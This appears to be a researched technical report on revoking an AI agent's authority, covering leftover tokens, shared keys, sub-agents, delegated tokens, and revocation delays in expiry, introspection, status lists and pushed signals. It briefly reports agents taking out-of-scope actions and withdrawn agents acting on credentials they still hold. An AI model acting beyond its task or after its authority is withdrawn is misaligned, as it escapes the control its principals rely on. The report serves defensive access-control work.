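# Revoking an AI agent's authority and stopping it from acting on access it still holds

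## Agents, principals and credentials: how access outlives authority

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through other systems, such as ordering goods, sending messages or changing records. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. The principal gives the agent authority, or permission to act, and can revoke it. To act, the agent also needs credentials. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that it should allow a request, such as a key, a token or a certificate.

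An agent usually receives its authority and credentials together, when someone sets it up, but the credentials can outlast the authority. A principal can dismiss an agent in one sentence while its keys still work in half a dozen systems where nobody has disabled them. Because "revocation" can mean either withdrawing authority or invalidating a credential, a person who has done the first may well believe they have done the second.

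Definitions of an agent vary a little. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), stresses that the model decides what to do while it is running, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. The timing of the decision matters most for revocation, because an old script with a leftover key will repeat what its programmer wrote, while an agent with the same key could do anything the key permits, including things nobody had in mind when they issued it.

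Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another party, who then acts under a separate identity. A buyer delegates to an agent when she lets it place orders under its own name up to some limit. The agent delegates in turn when it passes some of that authority to a sub-agent to do part of the job. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the record of each delegation as a verifiable grant that leads back to a principal with legal standing. South observes that many agents instead impersonate the user, so services cannot distinguish between the two. When an agent orders under the buyer's name, the service cannot block it without also blocking the buyer.

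### How a service decides

When a request arrives, the service has to establish who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may take the requested action (authorisation). South frames this as the question of whether this agent may take this action, for this principal, at this moment. To decide, the service relies mainly on the credential sent with the request, checking that the right issuer made it, that it has not expired and that it covers the action. Some services also check with the issuer that the credential is still valid, but many don't.

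The principal takes no part in any of this. A token issued at nine reflects the information the issuer had at nine. If the head of purchasing ends the agent's authority at ten and the token runs until eleven, a service that checks only the token will accept an order at half past ten and will have followed its rules correctly. The revocation delay is the longest time a credential can keep working after the principal withdraws the authority behind it. For a two-hour token that services accept without any other check, the delay is two hours.

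Whether an agent still has authority and whether its credentials still work are separate facts, and someone has to check both. An agent with authority but no working credentials is mostly a nuisance, as when a long task outlasts its token and stalls. An agent whose authority has ended is a withdrawn agent, and it can still act if its credentials work. It may just be continuing the last job it was given, without any malfunction or attack.

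Companies have the same gap with human staff, and close it by having IT work through a list of accounts on the day someone leaves. An agent often has no leaving date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says revocation is harder for agents than for people. Its reasons to revoke include a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a changed prompt or model, a poisoned memory and a leaked credential. A personnel department would not normally hear about any of these. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues still listed how to revoke agents' keys among their open questions, along with how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action.

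### A purchasing agent whose creator leaves

Suppose an employee in a company's purchasing department creates an agent to buy laboratory supplies. After a year it has the following:

- An access token of its own, a short-lived credential that it sends with each request to the company's ordering system. The token lasts an hour. It is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it.
- A refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. The employee granted it when she connected the agent to the main supplier's shop.
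- An API key (a fixed secret string) for a freight service. IT issued the key to a stock-control script, and an invoicing script uses it as well.
- A sub-agent that compares suppliers' quotes.
- A second sub-agent that checks budgets, which the finance team also uses for its own work.
- An order scheduled for next week.

The shared key and the scheduled job are based on *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security opinion piece by someone at Sprinto, which sells compliance software. The article argues that when an agent with shared credentials is retired, nobody can tell which permissions belonged to it and which belong to programs still running.

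When the employee leaves, the company still has to decide what happens to her agent. Microsoft offers an automated workflow that transfers a leaver's sponsorship of an agent (the duty to oversee it) to her manager, and the agent keeps running. Switching off every agent a leaver was responsible for could disrupt a critical business process, as a column in SC Media points out. But suppose the company decides that nobody will take over the purchasing agent. Its authority ends that day, and someone uses the dashboard to delete it.

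The access left behind comes in three kinds. **Retained access** runs through the agent's own old credentials, here the access token and the refresh token. **Inherited access** runs through credentials passed down from a parent, a predecessor or a former user. The quote-comparing sub-agent has inherited access because its token derives from the purchasing agent's. A replacement agent would also have it if it picked up the stored refresh token, so the same secret can give the old agent retained access and the new one inherited access. **Borrowed access** runs through credentials that belong to someone else, such as the stock-control script's freight key. Three programs use that key, so the freight service cannot identify which of them sent a request.

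The budget-checking sub-agent is harder to classify because it works for both purchasing and finance. The access it inherited for its purchasing work should now end, but nobody has withdrawn its authority to work for finance.

Current products make it easy to borrow access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* describes an option in which everyone who runs an agent uses one shared connection. It advises builders to use a service account (an account for software) for that connection and to avoid a personal account unless they understand the risks. Agents in Slack generally have to use a shared connection, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, because Slack cannot pause a run while a user logs in.

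### What deleting the agent removes

An agent's entry on a dashboard is typically a configuration. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for agents that Anthropic hosts, lists the parts of a configuration, including a name, a model, a prompt and tools. Customers store credentials in a separate vault, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. If a customer supplies the details for refreshing an access token, Anthropic renews it whenever it expires. Customers retire an agent on this platform by permanently archiving it. The agent becomes read-only and nobody can start a new session with it, but "existing sessions continue to run".

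That is a design choice, since the same platform rechecks running sessions for another purpose. If a customer removes a region from the list of places where the model may run, the platform rejects the next turn of any session tied to that region. Anthropic says customers rely on this check for compliance. It could presumably apply a similar check to archived agents.

Other platforms handle deletion differently. LangChain's *Delete an agent* leaves a deleted agent's conversation threads readable but blocks new runs on them. Microsoft's *Delete an agent* does not delete a hosted agent that has active sessions unless the caller forces the deletion, which also deletes the sessions. In Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, many agent identities can share one parent "blueprint". Deleting the blueprint starts a background task that removes those identities, but Microsoft warns that they may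 remain for hours or days. An administrator can instead disable the identities, which stops them from authenticating but keeps their records.

Even the strictest of these platforms controls only its own records. The supplier, the freight service and the ordering system each keep a separate record of which credentials are valid, and a deletion on the dashboard does not change those records unless the platform passes it on.

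| What the agent had | Kind of access | After someone deletes the dashboard entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Retained | Works until it expires, up to an hour later |
| Refresh token | Retained | The supplier honours it until someone revokes it there or it expires; any surviving copy can obtain new access tokens |
| Freight API key | Borrowed | Works as before; cancelling it would also stop the stock-control and invoicing scripts |
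| Quote-comparing sub-agent | Inherited | Survives if it has its own entry and credentials, unless the platform removes sub-agents as well |
| Budget-checking sub-agent | Inherited, for purchasing work only | Survives, and should survive for finance |
| Next week's order | Depends on where the order is waiting | Goes out if the supplier or a sub-agent already has it; fails if it needs a new session of the deleted agent |

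The last row depends on whether the agent has already placed next week's order. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that run on a weekly or monthly schedule. If the order is a scheduled run that hasn't started, the bar on new sessions should stop it. If the agent placed the order yesterday for delivery next week, the order is in the supplier's system and the company has to cancel it there.

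Help Net Security suggests testing whether an agent has gone by comparing when the organisation disabled its identity with when anything last acted under that identity. If the last action came later, the agent is still at work. The test takes little effort and would catch most retained access. However, the purchasing agent could pass with much of its access intact, because the freight service logs use of the freight key under the stock-control script's name, and a sub-agent may act under its own identity.

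### What surveys found about agents that nobody retires

It is hard to say how often companies leave agents in this state. The main evidence is four surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit. In each case, a company that sells products for managing this kind of access paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The survey closest to the subject is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which Token Security paid for. CSA surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Only 21% reported a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that their organisation fully retires them. Controls for earlier stages were far more common, with 68% reviewing agents' permissions. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post on Token Security's blog, adds that 52% have a defined process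 for creating agents or bringing them into service.

The survey's best-known figure comes from the announcement, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) states that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" in their environments. The question seems to have been narrower. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% had, in the past year, discovered at least one agent or workflow that security or IT did not previously know about. For 41%, this had happened more than once. The result does not show that 82% have unknown agents running today, because an agent that has been discovered is no longer unknown and a "workflow" may be much simpler than an agent. Simko's version is different again, referring to agents created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. On any of these wordings, the result matters for offboarding,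 since a company can hardly retire an agent it has no record of.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) gives a similar picture of policy. It reports on a survey that Oasis Security paid for, which collected 383 responses in August and September 2025. It found that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy "for creating or removing AI identities". That wording covers both creation and removal, so the share with no policy for removal is unclear. The survey's finding on speed is more telling. After a possible exposure, when somebody already suspects a problem, 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential.

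*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey sponsored by Strata Identity, found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% kept records that were not real-time. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. The survey had 285 respondents and ran in September and October 2025.

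These figures are all self-reports about processes and confidence. None comes from testing whether a retired agent's credentials still worked. A company may cancel keys diligently without a formal process, or have one and still overlook a shared key.

The survey that Aembit paid for gives more insight into why revoking an agent's access can be difficult. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers 228 IT and security professionals surveyed in January 2026. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 43% named a shared or generic service account, 31% said that agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 36% said that agents have a dedicated identity (respondents could pick several answers). Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. The Cloud Security Alliance's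 headline, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), again overstates the data, because the 68% includes everyone who did not choose "very clearly".

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a developer typically creates a long-lived credential for a service account, embeds it in a configuration file and gives it standing permissions, and no one reviews it afterwards. Baron's figures fit this pattern fairly well, since 33% of respondents were unsure how often their agents' credentials change and 9% said they rarely or never do.

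Even so, 64% of respondents were moderately or very confident that they could rapidly revoke the access of an agent that behaved unexpectedly or maliciously. The most common methods were disabling the agent's identity and revoking its active session tokens, at 49% each. Shutting down the agent's computing environment was the method for 42%, and 7% had no clear mechanism. The confidence question was about an emergency, when someone is watching the agent and willing to accept disruption. Nobody watches a retired agent that way, and if it ran on a shared account, disabling the identity also cuts off every other program that uses it.

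## How a credential names both an agent and the person it acts for

Whether a service can block an agent without blocking its user depends on what the agent's credential contains. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two arrangements. Under **impersonation**, a service that reads the agent's token sees only the user, while under **delegation** the token names the user and the agent separately.

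In the crudest form of impersonation, the user gives the agent her password or her own token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this a common pattern. An issuer can also create an impersonation token on purpose and limit it to one hour, a few permissions or a single use, so impersonation doesn't have to give the agent unlimited access. In either form, the credential doesn't name the agent.

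When a token names both the employee and the agent, a service can refuse every request made for the employee, every request from the agent, or only the requests this agent makes for this employee. If a colleague uses the same agent, the company can stop the agent's work for the employee without affecting its work for the colleague.

Some agents don't need to name a person in their tokens. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says he would run an agent that sorts support tickets under its own identity alone, because it does a job for the business. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer should carry the engineer's identity as well as its own. The purchasing agent fits both cases, because it buys for the department but connects to the main supplier's shop in the employee's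 name.

### Exchanging a user's token for a delegated one

Many of these tokens come from OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the screen where a user lets one application access data in another. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and other services accept them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a key requirement behind OAuth was that access continue while the user is absent. This suits an agent that works overnight, but it also means a service has no reason to check whether an absent user has left for good.

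RFC 8693 adds a way to trade one token for another. For the purchasing agent and the company's own ordering system, an exchange could go like this:

1. The employee logs in, and the application she is using passes the agent a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The agent logs in to the authorisation server with its own credentials. It sends the subject token, an actor token that identifies the agent, the name of the system it wants to reach and the permissions it wants there.
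3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy lets this agent act for this employee. Her token may contain a field called `may_act`, which names a party eligible to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the ordering system.
5. The agent sends the new token with its order, and the ordering system checks the token before accepting the order.

The main fields of the new token might be:

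```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://orders.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1796122800
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the employee and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The scope lists what the token permits, which here is creating orders. The expiry time (`exp`), written as seconds since the start of 1970, is 11:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The remaining fields identify the issuer and the system that should accept the token. The issuer normally signs the whole token, so the agent cannot alter a field without invalidating the signature.

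Without the `act` line, this would be an impersonation token. The standard makes the actor token optional and lets the server decide whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still issue all its agents impersonation tokens.

The actor field has two limits that matter once somebody withdraws an agent. It holds only identity information, so the token cannot give the agent its own expiry date. The server can also nest one actor inside another to record a chain of delegation, but Jones and colleagues forbid services from basing access decisions on any actor in the chain except the current one. Suppose the company withdraws the purchasing agent while the quote-comparing sub-agent holds a token that names them both. The ordering system can read the withdrawn agent's name in the token, but under the standard it must not refuse the sub-agent's request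 for that reason.

The chain's reliability also depends on how well the issuer keeps records. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) argues that by the third hand-off an OAuth token has no cryptographic link to the agent or user who started the work. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the article recommends the principles behind formats that no major identity provider supported natively. In one such format, Macaroons, each holder can add restrictions to a token and nobody can remove them.

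An exchange also leaves the agent's token only loosely linked to the employee's. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event, so renewing the original token is not expected to change the new one. A server may revoke the new token when the original is revoked, but the protocol does not generally require this. The loose link hardly matters in the standard's own example, where the new token lasts one minute. However, the server may also issue a refresh token if the agent needs access after the original credential has stopped working. The agent can then continue for as long as the server honours the refresh token, even if the employee's token has expired or been revoked.

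### Proving who sent the token

The sample token is a bearer token, usable by anyone who holds it, unless the server ties it to a key. NIST notes that bearer tokens, like fixed API keys, often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Proof of possession guards against the use of stolen copies by requiring the sender to show that it also holds the key.

NIST recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) for this. The agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent uses the secret key to sign a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The service checks that signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature without the secret key.

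Mutual TLS does much the same for the connection as a whole. On an ordinary secure web connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves that it controls the matching secret key. The service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the right certificate.

Both methods show only that the sender controls a particular key at that moment, not that nobody has copied the key or that the agent is following its principal's wishes. An agent whose authority has been withdrawn still passes either check, because the server issued the token to it and it still has the key. Proof of possession does make the clean-up easier, because if the key exists in only one place, destroying it makes every copy of the token useless.

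Thakker recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it. He also warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived access token is "a long-lived secret by another name". For the purchasing agent, an access token that lasts an hour gives little protection if the supplier's refresh token is stored in the same place.

Workload identity gives a running program its own credential. Under SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an identity service checks details such as the machine the program runs on and the account it runs under. If these match a registered entry, the service issues the program a short-lived certificate or token containing a name such as `spiffe://example.com/purchasing-agent`. The program needs no stored password, and the service keeps renewing the credential while the entry exists.

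A SPIFFE credential shows that the identity service recognised the program under that name. It does not identify the person the program is working for or show that she still wants the work done. Ten copies of an agent can share one name, and the name may stay the same when someone replaces the model. The credential is still useful for revocation, because the company can delete the entry for that name in the identity service. The agent then cannot renew its credential, and once the current one expires, it can no longer log in for further token exchanges.

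### The principal's permissions at the time of the request

These checks identify the sender and, in a delegated token, the person it acts for. Whether the agent may still act is a separate matter. The following rule ties its access to the principal's current position. At time *t*, the agent may do only what lies in all of these:

- *G*(*t*), the agent's own grant: what the principal has permitted it to do.
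- *S*(*t*), the task's scope: what the present job covers.
- *P*(*t*), the principal's permissions: what the principal may do at time *t*.

In symbols:

**Allowed(*t*) = *G*(*t*) ∩ *S*(*t*) ∩ *P*(*t*)**

The sign ∩ means the overlap between sets, so an action missing from any set is forbidden. Thakker's version covers the grant and the principal's permissions, so the agent can do only what both it and the person may do. In their literature survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat a task grant as part of the user's authority, bounded by the organisation's policy. They also argue that systems must reassess authorisation as the work proceeds.

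Suppose the purchasing agent's grant covers orders of up to €5,000 from three approved suppliers, and its task is to buy laboratory consumables. Its principal is the employee, who at first may order any goods up to €2,000.

| Event | The principal's permissions | What the agent may order |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sets up the agent | Any goods, up to €2,000 | Laboratory consumables from the three suppliers, up to €2,000 |
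| She gets a promotion | Any goods, up to €20,000 | The same consumables, up to €5,000 |
| She moves to marketing | Printing and events only | Nothing |
| She leaves the company | None | Nothing |
| She dies while employed | None, although the staff directory may still list her old ones | Nothing, but services may accept its orders until the directory changes |
| She hands the agent to a colleague, who makes a new grant on the same terms | The colleague's: any goods, up to €1,000 | The same consumables, up to €1,000 |

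The promotion shows that the rule can widen an agent's authority as well as narrow it. The agent's limit rose from €2,000 to €5,000, though nobody decided to raise it. The grant capped the increase. If the employee had instead granted the agent "whatever I can do", a move to the treasury department might have given the agent access to the company's payments, limited only by the task's scope.

When she moves to marketing, the agent's purchasing authority ends even if nobody remembers the agent. The same is true when she leaves, if she is the principal. If the department is the principal, *P*(*t*) consists of the department's permissions, which her departure does not change, so the agent can continue under a new supervisor. This is a good reason to settle Thakker's question, whether an agent works for the business or for one person, before giving the agent any credentials.

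A death differs from a resignation mainly in how the company learns of it. A resignation comes with a date, so IT can prepare. After a death, the directory may still list the employee's permissions for days, and a service that checks it will apply the rule correctly but to outdated information. For a private customer, there may be no employer or directory, and a shop may be unable to tell whether she has died or is on holiday while her agent keeps ordering.

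Changing the name on the dashboard to the colleague's doesn't change the agent's existing tokens, which still have the employee as their subject. The colleague has to grant the agent access himself, and the agent has to obtain new tokens under that grant. The company then has to revoke the old credentials, above all the supplier's refresh token. Until it does, the agent holds credentials for two principals and could use whichever set permits more. Services should judge each request against the permissions of one principal, never against both sets combined. Moving sponsorship to the departing employee's manager, as Microsoft's workflow does, changes who oversees the agent but not whose permissions limit it.

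After a handover, the agent may also still have saved data that the employee could read but her colleague cannot, such as a confidential price list. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can outlast access to its source. Clearing the agent's memory would solve this, but would also erase what the agent had learned about the job.

The task's scope is the hardest set in the rule to enforce. A service can look up a person's spending limit, but it has no obvious way to check whether an order is what the employee meant by a laboratory consumable. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it finds out what it needs along the way. South and colleagues therefore recommend structured limits on resources, such as a list of permitted suppliers, as the foundation. They consider plain-language instructions useful for describing tasks but too unreliable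 to be the only control.

An agent can stray outside its task even without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of coding agents. One measured benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and none of the papers on access control addressed the problem. Rashidi does describe PORTICO, a system that gives an agent time-limited permissions for each subtask and withdraws them when the subtask closes. This handles the end of a task well, but the agent can still misuse whatever its permissions cover while the subtask is open.

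### When a system copies permissions at consent

The rule fails if a system records the principal's permissions when she consents, at time *t*₀, and keeps using that copy. The system then applies *G*(*t*) ∩ *S*(*t*) ∩ *P*(*t*₀), so later changes to the principal's permissions have no effect.

Suppose the employee connects the agent to the supplier's shop in January, when her limit is €2,000, and the shop stores that limit with the refresh token. In June the company lowers her limit to €500. In July the agent uses the refresh token, and the shop issues a new access token with the old limit of €2,000. The new token lasts only an hour, but its short lifetime doesn't help, because the shop copies the limit it stored in January into every renewed token.

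There are two ways to fix this. The token can identify the employee and the agent without listing her permissions, and the service can look those up for every request. Or the server can copy the permissions into short-lived tokens, reading her current ones each time it issues or renews a token. The second method needs fewer lookups, but outdated permissions can stay in use for up to one token's lifetime. Under either method, the scope she approved in January is still useful as an upper limit, but it should never count as evidence of what she may do today.

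The shop belongs to another company and cannot read the employer's directory, so it can apply the rule only if the employer reports changes or the shop asks about them. The arrangements between the two companies determine how quickly the shop learns of a change.

A copy written by a language model can also become outdated. South and colleagues propose that a user describe an agent's limits in ordinary words, then review the formal rules a model writes from that description. In their example, the user allows access to a project's directories except for the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". The review makes mistakes easier to catch, but a rule that lists folders by name may not cover a folder added later for the next year's finances.

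### A delegation that the user signs

South and colleagues built their proposal, published in January 2025, on OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles user logins. The user first logs in with an OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The proposal then uses three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** is the ordinary login token that represents the person.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can also describe its abilities, its limitations and its relationships to other systems.
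- The **delegation token** authorises the agent to act for the user. It refers to both of the other tokens and can state the agent's goal and the limits on it.

The user signs the delegation token herself, so a service can check that she knowingly made the delegation. In a standard token exchange, the authorisation server attests to the delegation instead. The token should also include a way to tell when it is no longer valid, such as an expiry date or an address where services can check for revocation.

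The signature is good evidence of what the user authorised, but it does not show that she still has the permissions she passed on. It remains mathematically valid after she changes jobs or dies. A service therefore has to check her current permissions separately, and the company must be able to revoke a delegation that a former employee signed. A colleague who takes over the agent would have to sign a new token, because nobody can replace her name with his in the old one.

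South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, signed statements that a service can check without always relying on one central provider. A user can disclose only the facts that the service needs. They favour combining these credentials with OpenID Connect, partly because OpenID Connect already has well-tested support for refreshing and revoking tokens.

Their proposal is still a research design and leaves open, among other things, how to test whether a model has translated a user's instructions correctly. In November 2026, Zhou and Zhang still classed authenticated delegation as a proposal. They said the industry protocols already in use between agents and tools cover authentication but only coarse permissions.

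### The standards in late 2026

Companies can already use several of the parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols, has published a standard for token exchange, and NIST lists OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP among the tools available now. Most of the remaining work is combining them so that services in different companies read an agent's token the same way.

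The OpenID Foundation published its agent identity paper, by South and others, on 7 October 2025 and announced it in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The paper surveys what developers can use today and sets out an agenda for the rest, but it is not a technical standard. Its topics include chains of delegation and agents that act for several users, such as the budget-checking sub-agent that serves both purchasing and finance. In a reply to NIST in March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the paper as a call to action and said the identity infrastructure that agents depend on was still maturing.

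The IETF draft closest to the problem is *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). McGuinness notes that existing specifications provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token or to classify the type of actor. Without an agreed classification, the label "purchasing-agent" may not show whether the actor is an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person. The draft was an individual submission from April 2026, not a standard. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and this version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

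NIST's August post also named several emerging specifications. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant build on existing identity protocols. Transaction Tokens would carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that permissions narrow as work passes from one to the next.

NIST has moved from asking questions to setting principles. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft by Booth and colleagues until 2 April and received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under the ten tenets, as Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched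 it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked implementations. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

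Agents that individuals bring to a service are further from a solution. A company can register its own agents, but a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared her password, the shop may not know an agent is there. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at how to issue agents credentials tied to their users. In August, NIST described that work as in its early phases.

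## How services find out that authority has ended

When a company withdraws its purchasing agent, the news has to reach the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens (the issuer), the ordering system, and every other service that accepts those tokens.

How quickly the issuer is notified that authority has ended depends mostly on people. Someone has to enter the change in the right console, or the personnel system has to report that an employee has left. No protocol limits the time this takes, *d*. Expiry, direct queries, status lists and pushed signals all work from outdated information until the issuer is notified.

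*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would help when two companies are involved. It describes a request that one company's login system can send to another company's authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her log in again. The employer could use it to revoke the refresh token at the supplier's shop, but this would also end the employee's own access to the shop. The February 2026 draft was due to lapse on 29 August unless renewed.

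### Expiry

With expiry alone, services receive no notice that the agent's authority has been withdrawn. The issuer writes an expiry time into each access token, and the service compares that time with its own clock. When the token expires, the agent uses its refresh token to ask for another, and the issuer refuses if someone has recorded the withdrawal.

In the worst case, the issuer hands out a new token just before it records the withdrawal. If the issuer takes time *d* to record the withdrawal and a token lasts for time *L*, the revocation delay is then *d* + *L*. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, may take up to an hour to respond to the deletion of a user's account because it waits for the existing token to expire.

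Pressing a "revoke" button may not shorten the wait for an access token to expire. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security firm ERNW's blog, explains that revoking a user's sessions in Entra cancels only the refresh tokens. An access token already issued can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

A network failure doesn't lengthen this delay, because the service doesn't need to contact the issuer. If the agent loses contact with the issuer, it can't renew its token and has to stop when the current one expires, even if it still has authority.

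A shorter token lifetime reduces how long an agent can keep using its access after its authority ends. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, which requires more frequent renewals. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks".

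South proposes limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a lot in a short time. A purchasing agent with a credential for three orders can place at most three, however late the service learns that the credential was withdrawn. This limit is harder to enforce when several services accept the same credential, because they need a shared record of how often the agent has used it, and a service that works offline cannot consult one.

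### Asking the issuer

A service can also ask the issuer about a token directly. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, sets out the standard procedure:

1. The service logs in to the issuer and sends it the token.
2. The issuer checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired, that nobody has revoked it and that this service may accept it.
3. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token, it can add details such as the user and the permitted actions.
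4. The service accepts or refuses the agent's request. It may also keep the reply and reuse it for later requests.

If the service checks with the issuer every time, the revocation delay is *d* plus a fraction of a second. If it reuses replies for time *C*, the delay can rise to *d* + *C*, because the last favourable reply may have arrived just before the issuer recorded the withdrawal. A service may not keep a reply beyond the token's expiry, so the delay never exceeds *d* + *L*. Richer says highly sensitive systems can be set not to store replies.

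The standard has no rule for a service that cannot reach the issuer. If the service refuses tokens it cannot check, an outage stops every agent once the stored replies expire. If it accepts them, the delay goes back to *d* + *L*, and anyone able to block the connection can keep an agent whose authority has been withdrawn working until its token expires. Refusing seems the better default for orders that cost money.

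Some large providers don't offer introspection. According to Insinuator, Entra doesn't because Microsoft considers an extra round trip for every request too much overhead at its scale. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. The delay would matter little for a purchasing agent, since the check takes far less time than choosing what to order.

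OAuth also has a standard token revocation request, which Entra doesn't support either. The request goes only to the issuer. As Insinuator points out, it has no effect on a service that checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer.

### Published status lists

Asking the issuer about tokens one at a time is slow and shows it which services each agent uses. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) avoids both problems by having the issuer publish the status of many tokens together. In November 2026 the draft was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication as an internet standard.

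The issuer gives each token a position in a list and writes that position and the list's web address into the token. In the simplest version, each position holds one bit, 0 for valid and 1 for invalid. The issuer compresses and signs the list. A service downloads it, checks the signature and reads the bit at the token's position. One download can cover millions of tokens, and the issuer doesn't learn which one the service checked.

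With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended. This would suit the purchasing agent after its creator has left and before the company decides who, if anyone, will take it over.

The revocation delay depends on how often the issuer publishes a list (*U*) and how long a service keeps its copy (*T*). The sample list in the draft allows services to keep it for 12 hours. Suppose the issuer publishes at midnight and noon, and records a withdrawal at one minute past midnight. A service that downloads the list at 11:59 gets the midnight version, which still shows the token as valid, and may rely on that copy until 23:59. The longest possible delay is *d* + *U* + *T*, here *d* plus 24 hours, unless the token expires first.

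Looker and colleagues recommend counting the storage time from the download to spread the load on the server. For critical uses, a service can count from the moment the issuer signed the list, which in this example reduces the worst case to about 12 hours. Both schedules are too slow to help with a token that lasts an hour, so lists that change this slowly are useful only for credentials that last for days or months.

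During an outage, two time limits in the list determine how long a service can use an old copy. The storage time is advisory, and a service *should* fetch a new copy when it runs out. The expiry time is binding, and a service *must not* rely on the list after that. A service that cannot fetch a new copy could therefore keep using its old one until the list expires. In the draft's sample, the list expires 7,000 days after the issuer signed it. The sample only illustrates the format, but if a developer copied its values, a service could rely on an outdated list for 19 years.

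### Pushed signals

The issuer can also tell services about a withdrawal as soon as it records one. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework defines how companies send each other these messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about access, which apply to "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation has approved both as final specifications (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*).

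For the purchasing agent, the process would go like this:

1. The ordering system arranges to receive messages from the issuer.
2. When IT revokes the agent's session, the issuer sends a signed "session revoked" message that identifies it.
3. The ordering system checks the signature and records the revocation.
4. When the agent next sends its token, the ordering system finds the revocation and refuses the request, although the token has not expired.

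If the message takes time *S* to arrive and take effect, the revocation delay is *d* + *S*. The framework lets the issuer push messages or the service collect them, according to a draft by Tulshibagwale (2024). If the service collects them every five minutes, *S* can be five minutes or more. A CAEP message can record both when the revocation happened and when the issuer created the message. In the specification's example, these times are 168 seconds apart.

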